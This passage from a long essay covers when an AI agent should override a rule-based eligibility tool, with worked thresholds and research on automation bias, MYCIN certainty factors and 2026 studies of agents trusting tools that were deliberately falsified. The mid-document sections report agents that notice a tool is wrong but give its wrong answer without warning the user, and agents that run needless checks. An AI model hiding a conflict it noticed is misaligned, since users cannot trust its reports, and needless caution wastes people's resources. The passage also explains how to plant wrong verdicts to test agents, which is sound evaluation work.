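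- If 70 were wrong, the agent corrects 70 and spoils 30. The number of right answers is 900 + 70 − 30 = 940, so accuracy rises to 94%.

The agent breaks even if 50 of the 100 verdicts it overrides are wrong. An agent can do much better than chance and still lower accuracy, because the tool's right verdicts outnumber its wrong ones by nine to one. About ten of 100 verdicts picked at random would be wrong, so an agent that finds 40 does four times better than chance, but it still spoils 60 right verdicts. Even an agent that noticed 70% of the wrong verdicts and objected to only 10% of the right ones would correct 70 and spoil 90.

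The more accurate a tool is, the harder it is to justify overriding it. If the tool is right in 990 cases out of 1,000, an agent that catches seven of the tool's ten mistakes improves on it only if it overrides fewer than seven of the 990 correct verdicts.

High confidence alone is not a good enough reason for the agent to override the tool, even if that confidence is accurate on average. Suppose the agent is 95% confident in each of 100 cases and is right in 95 of them. If the tool disagrees with it only in the five cases it got wrong, every override would be a mistake, although the agent was 95% confident each time.

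In *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) consider two or more parties whose probabilities are calibrated, meaning that when a party gives a probability of 80%, the answer is "yes" in 80% of those cases. They prove that any fixed method of turning these probabilities into a single yes or no does worse than the least accurate party in some situations, unless it essentially always follows the same party. The only exception is that it can follow another party when that party is completely certain, because a calibrated party that is certain can't be wrong. The result applies to averaging the probabilities, taking a majority vote, and following whoever is most confident. Peng and colleagues therefore suggest leaving the decisions to one party and letting the other correct only obvious mistakes.

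The theorem is about guarantees, and combinations can still work well if the parties' mistakes are independent or if somebody has data on how they behave together. A benefits office can collect that data, and it needs to know how often the tool was wrong in past cases where the agent disagreed with it. The office can't work this out from the overall accuracy of the tool or the agent.

### When one mistake is worse than the other

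So far every mistake has counted the same. Suppose instead that a tool checks whether an agent may delete a customer's records, and that wrongly allowing a deletion costs nine times as much as wrongly forbidding one. The tool returns "forbidden", and the probability that this verdict is wrong is *p*. Following the verdict costs *p* × 1 on average, while overriding it costs (1 − *p*) × 9. Overriding pays only if

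*p* > 9(1 − *p*), which means *p* > 0.9.

The agent should override the verdict only if the verdict is more than 90% likely to be wrong. If the tool had returned "allowed", the harms of wrongly following and wrongly overriding the verdict would be swapped, and the agent should override it if it was more than 10% likely to be wrong.

These thresholds are the best argument for the one-way arrangement, in which the agent may be stricter than the tool but never more lenient. An agent should seldom override "forbidden" at these thresholds, and it may not be able to tell a verdict that is 85% likely to be wrong from one that is 95% likely to be, so little is lost by taking away its power to do so. Accuracy is a poor guide here. If the 100 verdicts overridden in the earlier example were all "forbidden" and 70 of them were wrong, accuracy would rise to 94%, but total harm would rise by 200 units,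 because the agent would have avoided 70 mistakes that do 1 unit of harm each and made 30 that do 9 units each.

The harm from these thresholds falls on people who are wrongly refused. If 100 refusals are each 85% likely to be wrong, the agent lets them all stand, which leaves about 85 people wrongly refused to avoid wrongly allowing about 15. At the threshold for overriding an approval, the agent may block nine legitimate requests for every bad one it stops. This is justified only if wrongly allowing a request is nine times as bad as wrongly refusing one, and the people who choose that ratio are seldom the ones who get refused.

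For the heating allowance, the ratio is probably reversed. Suppose the allowance is £300, and the council considers a wrongful refusal as bad as losing £900. Then the agent should override "not eligible" if the verdict is more than 25% likely to be wrong, and override "eligible" only if it is more than 75% likely to be wrong.

Letting the agent pay people whom the tool has refused is still risky, because claimants supply the documents the agent reads, and some would soon learn what to write to get paid. It is better to send doubtful refusals to a human official. If checking a claim costs £30 of the official's time, and the official nearly always gets it right, a "not eligible" verdict is worth referring when the chance that it is wrong exceeds 30/900, or about 3%. For an "eligible" verdict, the threshold is 30/300, or 10%.

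Even ordinary cases can exceed the 3% threshold. If one refusal in ten were wrong, as in the example of the thousand verdicts, the council should have an official check every refusal, whether or not the agent objected.

### The broken leg

Psychologists had been arguing since the 1950s about when an expert should overrule a formula. In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), Paul Meehl compared experts' judgement with predictions worked out mechanically from past cases. Some psychologists thought such predictions missed what was unique about each person. Gordon Allport, whom Meehl quotes, wrote that even if 80% of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, it is "a fatal non-sequitur" to conclude that this particular delinquent has an 80% chance of doing so. That objection would also rule out experts' predictions, since experts also rely on their experience of other people.

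Meehl accepted one kind of exception. Suppose a formula gives a 90% chance that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, and then we learn that the professor has just broken a leg. It makes sense to override the formula here because it didn't take the injury into account, the injury is easy to confirm, and it will almost certainly keep the professor from going.

The heating allowance claimant's hospital stay is a similar but slightly less clear case. The tool's inputs didn't include the stay, and a letter from the hospital can confirm it. But a broken leg changes what will probably happen, whereas the hospital stay raises the question of what the council's rule ought to mean. An agent can be sure that the stay happened and still be wrong about whether it should count as a break in residence.

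Experts also identify too many broken-leg exceptions. In a 1989 review of the research, Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl found that clinicians who were free to depart from a formula did this, and made more wrong changes than right ones. They were like the agent in the earlier arithmetic that overrides 100 verdicts when only 40 of them are wrong.

Meehl's 1996 preface, which Pollock quotes in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, mentions a later analysis of 136 studies, of which no more than 5% favoured clinicians' informal judgement over the mechanical method. This is strong evidence for formulas but less direct evidence about overrides, because the studies compared experts with formulas and did not test experts who had seen the formula's answer.

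Researchers had fitted Meehl's formulas to real outcomes. Somebody who writes a residence rule from a council's policy has no such outcomes to fit it to, so the rule may deserve less deference than those formulas. Whether AI agents find too many exceptions, as the clinicians did, has to be measured. It would be wise to assume that they might, since a language model can write a plausible reason for treating almost any case as special. To override a verdict, an agent should have to cite a specific fact, in a specific document, that the tool did not receive.

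### Why a tool's score is not an error rate

All these thresholds depend on the probability that a verdict is wrong. The history of MYCIN's certainty factors is a good reason not to take that probability from the scores some tools return with their verdicts.

Each MYCIN rule had a number between −1 and 1 for how strongly its evidence counted for or against a conclusion. If two rules supported the same conclusion with numbers *x* and *y*, the program combined them as *x* + *y* − *xy*. For example, 0.6 and 0.5 gave 0.6 + 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.8. Anyone who saw the 0.8 would probably read it as an 80% chance that the conclusion was true.

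Heckerman (1986), in *Probabilistic Interpretations for MYCIN's Certainty Factors*, notes that a certainty factor measures a change in belief in a conclusion, not how strongly to believe it. The same factor can therefore lead to very different final beliefs, depending on the starting belief. Heckerman's interpretation of the factors, which a later overview, *The Certainty-Factor Model*, explains, makes MYCIN's formula for combining them agree exactly with probability theory. The interpretation uses the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the conclusion is true than if it is false. A ratio of λ, when it is at least 1, corresponds to a factor of 1 − 1/λ. Factors of 0.6 and 0.5 therefore correspond to ratios of 2.5 and 2, which multiply to 5, giving a combined factor of 0.8.

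Evidence with a ratio of 5 multiplies the odds of the conclusion by five, so the result depends on how probable the conclusion was beforehand:

| Probability before the evidence | Probability after evidence with a factor of 0.8 |
|---|---|
| 1% | 5% |
| 20% | 56% |
| 50% | 83% |

MYCIN's creators had defined the factor differently, as the share of the remaining distance to certainty that the evidence covers. In *Probabilistic Reasoning and Certainty Factors*, Adams (1976) showed that this definition could rank conclusions in the wrong order. If evidence raises one conclusion from 80% to 90%, it covers half the remaining distance, so the factor is 0.5. If it raises another from 20% to 80%, the factor is 0.75, so the less likely conclusion gets the higher score.

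The formula for combining factors is also correct only if the pieces of evidence are independent of each other, both when the conclusion is true and when it is false. Heckerman gives the example of radio, television and newspaper reports that thousands of people had died after the Chernobyl disaster. All three came from one telephone interview, which makes them weaker evidence than three independent reports, but MYCIN's formula would give the same result in both cases. A benefits tool that used the formula could make the same mistake with a payslip and an employer's letter that were both printed from one payroll record. If they had factors of 0.6 and 0.5, the formula would give 0.8, although the letter added nothing to the payslip.

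Experts who choose factors by intuition can't easily satisfy this independence assumption, or even know they are making it. Adams gave an example, using a somewhat stricter form of independence, for a disease that one patient in eleven has. If one finding has a factor of 0.7 in favour of the disease, no other independent finding can have a factor above about 0.04 without making the probabilities impossible.

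The MYCIN team's own review, *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, also reports that early versions of the program added up the evidence for a conclusion and then subtracted the evidence against it. Eight or nine supporting rules could bring the total to 0.999, and a single opposing rule of 0.8 would then cut it to 0.199. MYCIN treated anything up to 0.2 as unknown, so one rule could cancel all the others. In about 1977 the team changed the formula, and the same evidence about the patient then gave 0.99, which is near certainty.

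Some of MYCIN's certainty factors also reflected how harmful a mistake would be. Its rules gave extra weight to *Pseudomonas* in patients with burns because this bacterium often causes fatal infections and resists most common antibiotics. That was good medicine, but it means that part of the score reflected the harm of missing the infection rather than how likely the infection was. An agent that compared such a score with a threshold already based on that harm would count the harm twice.

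These faults did little harm to MYCIN's advice. In 1979 Bill Clancey and Greg Cooper rounded the factors in its rules to coarser and coarser scales and reran the ten meningitis cases from its blinded evaluation. Even when the only positive values left were 0.5 and 1, the recommended treatment changed in three of the ten cases, although the list of suspected organisms changed in nine. One drug often works against many organisms, so MYCIN could prescribe well without precise factors. Adams thought that its short chains of reasoning also limited the harm, and warned that the same faults might do more damage in programs for other fields.

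A tool can therefore give good verdicts even if its scores are useless for deciding when to override it. Edward Shortliffe, who helped create certainty factors, later wrote a paper with Heckerman on their limitations, *From Certainty Factors to Belief Networks*. The paper recommends belief networks instead, which represent how facts depend on one another and use ordinary probabilities.

Any score can become useful if somebody checks it against results. The builder collects past cases that the tool scored around 0.8, has people who know the work decide them, and counts how many of the tool's verdicts were wrong. The same goes for the confidence percentage a language model gives for its own answers.

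### A procedure for the heating allowance

The heating allowance tool returns only "eligible" or "not eligible", so the council has to estimate the tool's error rates from past claims. Officials decide a few hundred of these from the documents, without seeing what the tool or the agent concluded. They then sort the claims into groups. One is for refusals on which the agent and the tool agreed, another is for disagreements in which the agent could not point to any new fact, and the rest are for particular kinds of new fact, such as a hospital stay or irregular pay. The council counts how often the tool was wrong in each group. About 100 agreed refusals with no mistakes would suggest that the error rate for that group is below 3%, the level at which checking becomes worthwhile.

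With those figures and the costs given earlier, the agent deals with a new claim as follows:

1. It reads the documents and records its own answer, with reasons, before it calls the tool.
2. It calls the tool and compares the verdict with its own answer.
3. If they differ, it checks the values it sent. If it misread a payslip, it corrects the figure and calls the tool again. This is not an override, because the tool has now decided the right case.
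4. If they still differ, it looks for a relevant fact in the documents that the tool did not receive.
5. It finds the group to which the claim belongs. It sends a "not eligible" verdict to an official if such verdicts were wrong more than 3% of the time, and an "eligible" verdict if they were wrong more than 10% of the time. If the council has no figures for the group, it also sends the claim to an official. Otherwise it follows the verdict.

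For the claimant who came back from hospital two months ago, the agent's own answer is "eligible", but it enters two months of unbroken residence, as the rule literally requires, and the tool returns "not eligible". The values are correct, so the agent looks for a missing fact and finds the hospital letter. Suppose the council's files include 40 such refusals, and officials found that 36 of the claimants should have been paid. The true error rate for these refusals could be anywhere from about 77% to 96%, all far above 3%, so the agent sends the claim to an official, who approves it.

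The agent never pays a claim against the verdict, even in a group where the tool is almost always wrong. If officials keep approving claims from people who have been in hospital, the council should write that exception into Rule 2, so that the tool returns "eligible" for later claims of this kind and nobody has to override it.

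## Testing whether the agent trusts the tool too much or too little

The procedure for the heating allowance works only if the agent notices when a verdict conflicts with the documents and acts on it. An agent that trusts the tool too much lets wrong refusals stand, while one that trusts it too little sends officials many claims that the tool decided correctly. Too much trust is hard to spot in daily use because a tool that is usually right gives the agent few errors to catch. Researchers who study people solve this problem by making the tool wrong on purpose.

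### People who received wrong advice

In *User agreement with incorrect expert system advice* (1999), Dijkstra studied 71 people who received wrong advice from an expert system on several cases. Thirty-six of them agreed with it every time. Compared with the 35 who disagreed at least once, they reported less mental effort, thought the cases were easier, and did worse on questions about what they had read. Dijkstra concluded that they had trusted the program and hardly studied its advice. The experiment can't establish whether trust led to the low effort, since some people may have agreed because they wanted to finish the task quickly.

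People's trust in expert systems may come partly from how the advice is presented, apart from what it says. Dijkstra, Liebrand and Timminga (1998), in *Persuasiveness of expert systems*, found that 84 people considered expert systems more objective and rational than human advisers who gave the same arguments. They also thought a problem was easier when the advice supposedly came from an expert system and was written as if-then rules.

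Many electrocardiogram machines print their own interpretation of the heart's electrical trace, so doctors have long worked with this kind of advice. *The effect of erroneous computer interpretation of ECGs on resident decision making* (2009) reports a trial in which 105 doctors in specialist training read the same trace. Some were given a wrong computer reading, which said that the heart muscle was short of blood, and the others were given no reading. The wrong reading made no significant difference to how the doctors interpreted the trace. But 30% of those who had seen it recommended a procedure to restore blood flow to the heart, compared with 10% of the others. Among doctors who had themselves concluded that the heart was short of blood, the figures were 54% and 25%.

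The trial used only one trace, so the size of the effect may not carry over to other traces. It is still a useful lesson for testing, because an examiner who had asked only for the doctors' interpretations would have found nothing wrong.

Average accuracy can also hide the harm a tool does. Gadala's doctoral thesis, *Automation Bias* (2017), reviews many experiments in which a program improved people's overall results but misled them on particular cases. In one, computer readings of electrocardiograms raised the share of findings that doctors interpreted correctly from 48.9% to 55.4%, but when the computer was wrong, their accuracy fell from 57% to 48%. In another experiment, a diagnostic program led doctors to the right answer 20 times and away from it 21 times, so they made the correct diagnosis in 55% of cases both before and after consulting it.

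Some of the largest effects occurred when a program flagged nothing. In breast cancer screening, a program can mark suspicious areas of an X-ray. Gadala describes two studies that deliberately included many cases on which such a program had failed. Readers caught 61% of the cancers with the program's help and 73% without it. When the program had put no mark on the image, they caught only 33%, compared with 54% unaided. The readers were free to look anywhere, but many apparently took a missing mark to mean there was nothing to find. An agent could make the same mistake when a safety tool returns "no alert" for a dangerous chemical.

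Experience only partly protects people from trusting a tool too much. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* reports an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 X-rays with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

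Doctors in ordinary practice seem to do better than this, though not well enough to rely on. In a Swedish region, software diagnosed one of two irregular heart rhythms in 988 patients and was wrong about 89 of them. According to *Erroneous computer-based interpretations of atrial fibrillation and atrial flutter*, the patients' doctors left 36 of those errors uncorrected, and 12 patients received blood-thinning drugs they didn't need. *Factors associated with physician modifications to automated ECG interpretations* reports that doctors changed about 30% of the automated readings of 159,630 traces. Less experienced doctors were more likely to leave a reading unchanged. But we can't tell from the 30% figure whether these doctors trusted the software too much or too little, because it doesn't measure whether their changes were improvements.

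There is some evidence for having the agent record its own answer before it calls the tool. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024), people used witness statements to judge whether defendants were guilty, with help from a supposed AI system. In the first experiment, which had 150 participants, the system's assessments were wrong, and people were less accurate when they saw the assessment before giving their own judgement than when they saw it afterwards. The effect on a language model could be different.

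### Alerts that clinicians dismiss

In hospitals the opposite failure is just as well documented. Prescribing software compares a new drug with the others a patient is taking and interrupts the doctor if the combination might be harmful. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) reviewed 44 studies of how clinicians respond and estimated that they override 79.8% of these alerts, with rates in individual studies ranging from 55.4% to 95.7%. An earlier review of 16 articles, *Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems* (2024), reported a 90% override rate, which remained high even where hospitals had greatly reduced the number of alerts.

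Clinicians can have a high override rate without being careless, and Gadala repeats a calculation that shows why. Suppose a warning system catches 99% of dangerous cases and raises a false alarm on 1% of safe ones, and one case in 1,000 is dangerous. In 100,000 cases it will raise 99 true alarms and 999 false ones, so only about one alarm in 11 is real. A doctor could therefore dismiss ten of every 11 alarms without making a mistake.

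The important question is which alerts clinicians dismiss, and the evidence on this is inconsistent and hard to interpret. In the studies that O'Sullivan and colleagues reviewed, the share of overridden alerts that clinicians should have heeded ranged from 3.2% to over 90%. One difficulty is that it is hard to tell from the most common reasons clinicians gave, such as "Will monitor", whether they had considered the alert. Only five of the 44 studies examined what happened to patients.

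People also reject advice from tools that raise few false alarms. Gadala describes experiments in which participants periodically disagreed with a reliable program even though they had no other information. Many agreed with it about as often as it was right. Doing this with a program that is right 80% of the time lowers a person's accuracy to 68%.

An agent doesn't get tired of interruptions, so the usual explanation for dismissed alerts may not apply to it. But it could still learn to dismiss alerts from past cases. If the developer lets it read a log with fifty dismissed alerts in a row, it may well dismiss the next one.

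### Fourteen models and three unreliable tools

In September 2026 Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, ran the same kind of experiment on agents. They gave 14 models three tools and secretly altered what the tools returned:

- For web search, the agents answered 418 factual questions. A program rewrote the search results so that they supported a wrong but believable answer, such as a former German chancellor in place of the current one.
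- For summaries, the agents could delegate the reading of a document to a sub-agent, meaning a second language model that does part of the job. The sub-agent's summary had one of its main claims replaced by a false one.
- For arithmetic, the agents could run code to solve 300 problems. The experimenters multiplied or divided each number in the output by a factor of up to two, and in half of the problems they also reversed its sign.

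Yang and colleagues then counted how often the false content appeared in the agent's final answer. Some of these errors are excusable, because people give agents search tools to find out things the agents don't know. They therefore repeated the count on only the questions that the model had answered correctly in at least two of three attempts without the tool. A false answer to one of these questions means that the tool led the agent to replace a right answer with a wrong one.

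| Tool | Wrong results that agents adopted | Right answers that wrong results displaced |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Sub-agent | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Code | 35.5% | 33.5% |

In web search, even the second column isn't always a sign of bad judgement. A model that remembers who the chancellor is may be unable to tell whether its memory is up to date. Yang and colleagues found that agents adopted wrong results more often for facts that change quickly, but the agents also gave up answers that could not have changed. All 14 models identified Laika as the first animal to orbit the Earth on their own, and several switched to Albert II, a monkey, after reading the altered results.

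Arithmetic is the clearest case because the answers are easy to check. The four GPT models solved between 85% and 94% of the problems without the tool. When the tool returned a wrong number, they abandoned about half of their correct answers.

Yang and colleagues also gave a subset of the search questions to four stronger models: GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6. Each adopted roughly half of the wrong answers, and wrong results displaced between 33% and 40% of the right ones.

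The size of the error mattered, but less than might be expected. When the search results gave an answer unrelated to the question, such as "11" for the German chancellor, agents still repeated it 12.6% of the time. When the code output was wrong by a factor of two to about 100, they adopted it 24.5% of the time.

### Noticing an error without correcting it

The agents that adopted a wrong result had often noticed that something was wrong. Full reasoning is available for two of the Qwen models. In the arithmetic runs where they gave the false number, their reasoning mentioned a conflict 88% and 96% of the time and contained the correct number 73% and 64% of the time. Across the search and arithmetic tests, only 4.2% of the final answers that adopted a wrong result included a warning to the user, and most of those warnings came from one model, Muse.

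This changes the reason for having the agent record its own answer first. Asking people to commit to an answer is meant to make them think harder, but an agent may work out the right answer and still hand over the tool's wrong one. The recorded answer is still useful because ordinary code can compare it with the tool's verdict and send the claim to an official when the two differ, even if the agent wouldn't have mentioned the difference.

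Yang and colleagues tried several ways to reduce the problem. The simplest was to add an instruction to the prompt. They instructed the model either to compare tool results with what it already knew, to check conflicting results with further tool calls, or to report conflicts to the user. For each tool, the table gives the share of wrong results that six models adopted, followed by their accuracy when the tool was right.

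| Instruction | Search: wrong adopted / accuracy when right | Sub-agent: wrong adopted / accuracy when right | Code: wrong adopted / accuracy when right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.4% / 94.2% | 39.0% / 68.1% | 40.2% / 99.8% |
| Compare with own knowledge | 67.6% / 90.9% | 29.3% / 63.7% | 31.2% / 100.0% |
| Check with more tool calls | 70.0% / 94.2% | 35.2% / 69.9% | 30.4% / 99.9% |
| Report conflicts | 72.0% / 93.3% | 38.0% / 66.4% | 38.6% / 99.9% |

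The instruction to compare reduced adoption most for search and summaries, but it also led models to reject some correct results. The instruction to check reduced adoption less for those two tools but barely lowered accuracy. Both are worth trying, though neither comes close to solving the problem. Calling a rule-based tool again is a poor way to check it, because it will return the same result for the same inputs. The agent needs a different source, such as the written policy or the claimant's documents.

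Labels helped even less. When Yang and colleagues marked the altered search results as low reliability and told the models to take the label into account, adoption fell from 75.4% to 70.3%. Further training models to prefer answers that resisted the wrong information also did little. At best, it lowered adoption by 4.7 points, and it also lowered accuracy on correct results by 1.7 points.

The same six models answered about 53% of the search questions correctly without the tool, and 94.2% when they had it and it was right. A model that learned to ignore search results would avoid the planted errors but lose far more correct answers than it gained, so these findings don't justify distrusting tools in general.

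### The agent that copied its classifier

*When the Tool Decides* (Wang and Vemuri, June 2026) reported even stronger deference to a different kind of tool. The agents had to assign each research paper to one of 40 subjects. Their tool was a graph neural network, a learned classifier that predicted a paper's subject partly from its citation links to other papers. It made many mistakes on its own, so Wang and Vemuri did not need to plant any.

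An agent built on Qwen2.5 7B, a small model, gave the same answer as the classifier between 97.6% and 99.2% of the time, depending on how closely the papers' subjects matched those of their neighbours. Its answer matched the one it gave without the tool only 17% to 37% of the time. The agent could also have asked for a score that indicated when the classifier was likely to be wrong, but in 83% of cases it made a single call, read the predicted subject, and stopped.

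The prompt told the agent to gather evidence with the tools before answering, so its call to the classifier is weak evidence of trust. How it used the classifier's answer is better evidence. Wang and Vemuri use the word "parrot" for copying that answer, which makes the behaviour sound more foolish than it was. The model alone was correct on 16%, 20% and 42% of papers in the three groups, while the classifier was correct on 30%, 44% and 71%. An agent with no better information should have copied the classifier most of the time.

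Wang and Vemuri measure how much accuracy the agent loses by copying. They compare it with a hypothetical selector that always picks the best available answer for each paper, which would have been right 12 to 22 percentage points more often. However, some of the selector's answers came from a separate version of the agent that could look up the subjects of neighbouring papers. The copying agent didn't have that tool, so it can hardly be faulted for not using it. When they tried to predict from the available signals which answer to trust, their best method recovered no more than about a third of the difference.

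Low agreement with a tool is not good in itself. Mistral-7B and OLMo-2-7B, two models from other families, agreed with the classifier on 53% and 60% of papers but were right on only 32% and 36%. Copying the classifier on every paper would have made them right on 49%.

### Whether larger models defer less

Two findings about model size conflict less than they seem to. Yang and colleagues found that larger models generally adopted fewer wrong results. Wang and Vemuri found that agreement with the classifier rose with size, from 60% for a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters to 97% at 3 billion and 98% at 7 billion.

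The two studies tested models of very different sizes. Wang and Vemuri's smallest model, with 0.5 billion parameters, could barely call the tool, and when their 1.5-billion-parameter model departed from the classifier, it mostly made its answers worse. Much of the rise in agreement probably came from models becoming able to use a tool properly, and the rise had levelled off by 3 billion parameters. Most of the models in Yang and colleagues' study were well past that stage.

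They also counted different things. Yang and colleagues counted only wrong results, while agreement with a classifier includes the cases where the classifier is right, and a better model should agree with those.

Perhaps the most important difference is what a larger model can check the tool's answer against. It knows more facts and does sums more reliably, so it is more likely to recognise a false search result or a wrong total, but it isn't necessarily better than a specialised classifier at placing a paper among 40 subjects. If this explanation is right, larger models should defer less only where their size helps them work out the answer independently. Even then, the pattern doesn't always hold. In arithmetic, an open GPT model with 120 billion parameters adopted 58.0% of the wrong results, while the 20-billion-parameter version adopted 54.6%.

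A builder therefore can't assume that the next model will defer more or less than the current one, which is a reason to rerun the test after each upgrade.

### Confidence and needless checks

If agents were less confident when a tool had misled them, a builder could have a person check the doubtful cases. Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Dichotomy*, measured how confident a small model was in its wrong answers. On one set of factual questions, its average confidence in them was 88% without tools, 90% with a search tool, and 95% after training to use that tool. In mathematics, where the model could run code, its confidence in wrong answers fell instead. On one set of competition problems, it went from 97% without the tool to 92% with it and 87% after training.

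Xuan and colleagues attribute the difference to the noise in search results and the exact feedback that code gives. A rule-based tool is as exact as a code interpreter, but a wrong rule produces no error message. Like a search result, the tool's verdict is outside information that the agent may have no way to verify. Even the better of these figures is an average confidence of 87% in answers that were all wrong. The pilot study used a single model with three billion parameters, and larger models may be better calibrated. Xuan and colleagues also reduced the gap between confidence and accuracy considerably by rewarding well-calibrated confidence during training.

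Agents can also be too cautious. In *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, Chu and Huang (2026) built 324 scenarios in which a model works with an unreliable partner and decides three times whether to rely on it, check it, help it or work around it. The rules specify how reliable the partner is and what everything costs, so the best choice can always be calculated. GPT-5.6 Sol made the best choice at all three stages in 96.9% of the scenarios. The other six models did so in 56.5% to 81.5%.

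Those six often ran tests that cost more than they were worth. In one scenario, a test of a junior colleague cost 0.30 and would have reduced the expected loss by 0.046, yet six of the seven models ran it. In 32 scenarios, the best first move was to skip the test, but Claude Sonnet 5 tested in 29 of them and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 26. The models ran 108 needless tests in those scenarios, 61 of which could not have improved any later decision.

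Sonnet 5 was also included in Yang and colleagues' search test, where it adopted about half of the false answers. Framing probably explains why the model looked gullible in this test and suspicious in Chu and Huang's. Chu and Huang's prompts describe an imperfect partner and put a price on checking it, while an agent with a search tool gets a page of results and no hint that anyone has altered them. A tool's description can make an agent more trusting or more suspicious, so whoever writes it should test it along with the model.

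Chu and Huang also gave models the exact probabilities that the partner was reliable. Claude Haiku 4.5 corrected six of its eight mistakes but made five new ones, and GPT-6 Luna corrected four of six but made three new ones. For the heating allowance, the council plans to use the tool's error rate in each group of claims to decide which ones go to an official. These results suggest it would be unwise to put those rates in the prompt and let the agent weigh them. The agent would only have to identify the claim's group if ordinary code looked up that group's error rate and compared it with the threshold.

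### How a rule-based tool differs

The experiments by Yang and colleagues and by Wang and Vemuri used a search engine, a second language model, a code interpreter and a learned classifier. None of these is a rule-based classifier for legal or safety questions. The code interpreter is the closest because it follows fixed instructions exactly, but the agent writes those instructions itself and can often do the calculation without them.

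How an agent treats a verdict on residence probably depends on what other information it has. If it has the council's written policy and the tenancy agreement, it can check the verdict much as it would check a sum. If it has only the tool's description, it is closer to the agent with the graph classifier, which had little basis for disagreeing. An official-sounding name might also add to the tool's authority. Dijkstra and colleagues found that advice set out as rules made people think a problem was easier. Because language models learn from what people write, this is a reason to test agents for the effect, though it isn't evidence that the effect exists.

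The published figures therefore give good reason to expect that an agent will sometimes defer blindly to a tool, but they don't reliably predict how often. An agent that accepted 35.5% of a code interpreter's mistakes may accept a different share of an eligibility tool's mistakes.

### Planting wrong verdicts

A builder can directly measure how much the agent defers to a particular tool. For the heating allowance, the council could take 400 past claims that officials have decided from the documents, half of which deserved payment. It would need to run them through a copy of the system that cannot send money or letters.

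1. The agent first decides every claim three times without the tool. The builder marks a claim as one the agent can solve alone if it is right at least twice, which is the standard Yang and colleagues used.
2. The builder replaces the tool with a stand-in that returns whatever verdict the builder has chosen, in the tool's usual format. If the real tool gives reasons, the stand-in must give reasons that fit its verdict.
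3. The agent handles every claim twice, once when the stand-in returns "eligible" and once when it returns "not eligible". It therefore meets one right and one wrong verdict on each claim. Each run starts afresh, so that the agent can't learn from one case that the tool is unreliable.
4. The builder counts what the agent did with the claim, according to the system's log, and ignores what it wrote about its doubts. The doctors with the wrong electrocardiogram reading would have passed a test of their stated opinions.

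A test for overtrust has to deliver the wrong verdict through the tool. When Yang and colleagues gave six models false code outputs as information from the user, the models adopted 1.8% of them, compared with 40.2% when the same outputs came back from a tool call. The two conditions also differed in other ways, but a builder who tests the agent by typing wrong verdicts into the prompt could greatly underestimate how much it overtrusts the tool.

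Some of the planted errors should also be hard to spot. Reversing the verdict on a simple claim, with fourteen months' residence and a low income, produces an obvious mistake that a working rule engine would never make. Agents resist obvious errors better than plausible ones, so a test with only obvious errors would probably understate how much the agent defers. The builder should add claims that the real tool has got wrong, such as those with hospital stays, and claims where a weekly wage was entered as a monthly one. The builder should report results for these two groups separately, because the agent should correct a wage error itself but send a claim with a hospital stay to an official.

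Suppose the runs with "not eligible" come out like this:

| Claims for which the tool returned "not eligible" | Agent let the refusal stand | Agent sent the claim to an official |
|---|---|---|
| 160 that deserved payment, which the agent can solve alone | 72 | 88 |
| 40 that deserved payment, which it can't solve alone | 36 | 4 |
| 200 that did not deserve payment | 188 | 12 |

The first row measures excessive trust. The agent had been getting these claims right, but it changed its answer on 45% of them because of the tool's output. The second row mostly reflects the agent's ability, so a more sceptical prompt would do little to improve it, though better documents or a better model might. The third row shows the effect of distrust, since the agent passed on 6% of the correct refusals for no good reason. The runs with "eligible" need a separate table, because an agent can trust approvals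 too much and refusals too little, or the reverse.

Next, the builder changes one thing and repeats the test. The builder could tell the agent to check the verdict against the written policy, change the order in which the agent answers and calls the tool, or give the tool a plainer name. Suppose the new instruction reduces the share of wrong refusals that the agent lets stand from 54% to 40% (from 108 to 80 of 200), but doubles the share of correct refusals that it overrides, from 6% to 12%.

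The new instruction is an improvement only if the real tool is wrong often enough, which the test can't measure because the builder chose the verdicts. Suppose the tool issues 1,000 refusals a year and 2% of them are wrong. The new instruction would catch about 2.8 more of the 20 wrong refusals, worth £2,520 at the council's figure of £900 each. It would also send officials about 62 more claims, costing £1,850 at £30 each. If only 1% of refusals were wrong, the benefit would halve to £1,260 while the cost would hardly change, and the council should keep the old instruction.

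With 200 claims in each group, chance could account for much of the difference between 54% and 40%. The true improvement could be from about 4 to 24 percentage points, so the council would need to test more claims for a decision this close.

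## Keeping the rules up to date and paying for it

If the council writes a hospital exception into Rule 2, the heating allowance tool will be right about more claims, but only until the policy changes again. Digital Equipment Corporation learned how much work such changes require after it took over R1, the program that configured its VAX computers, and renamed it XCON. *R1 And Beyond*, Polit's account from inside the company, describes the handover. Most of the engineers Digital put in charge of the program had no expertise in AI, and none knew the language McDermott had written it in. They needed about a year, and a lot of help from Carnegie-Mellon, before they could maintain it themselves.

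Digital then acquired a second expert system, which helped sales staff put orders together. The XCON group had no time to look after it, so the company had to train more people, through a fourteen-week course followed by a nine-month apprenticeship. By 1984 XCON had grown from 750 rules to 2,500, and Polit thought maintenance was probably the largest cost of an expert system.

### Why XCON became harder to change

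Soloway, Bachant and Jensen (1987), in *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME*, report that XCON had 6,200 rules after seven years and that about half of them changed every year. That is roughly 60 rules a week. They changed largely because the products changed. The rules also drew on a database of about 20,000 parts, according to Neumann (1988) in *Configuration Expert Systems*.

Wright, Weixelbaum and colleagues report in *A Knowledge-Based Configurator that Supports Sales, Engineering, and Manufacturing* that some of AT&T's telephone equipment changed nearly as fast as Digital's. They found the timing of the changes harder to deal with than the rate, because the people who maintained the program had no say in when a new product would go on sale.

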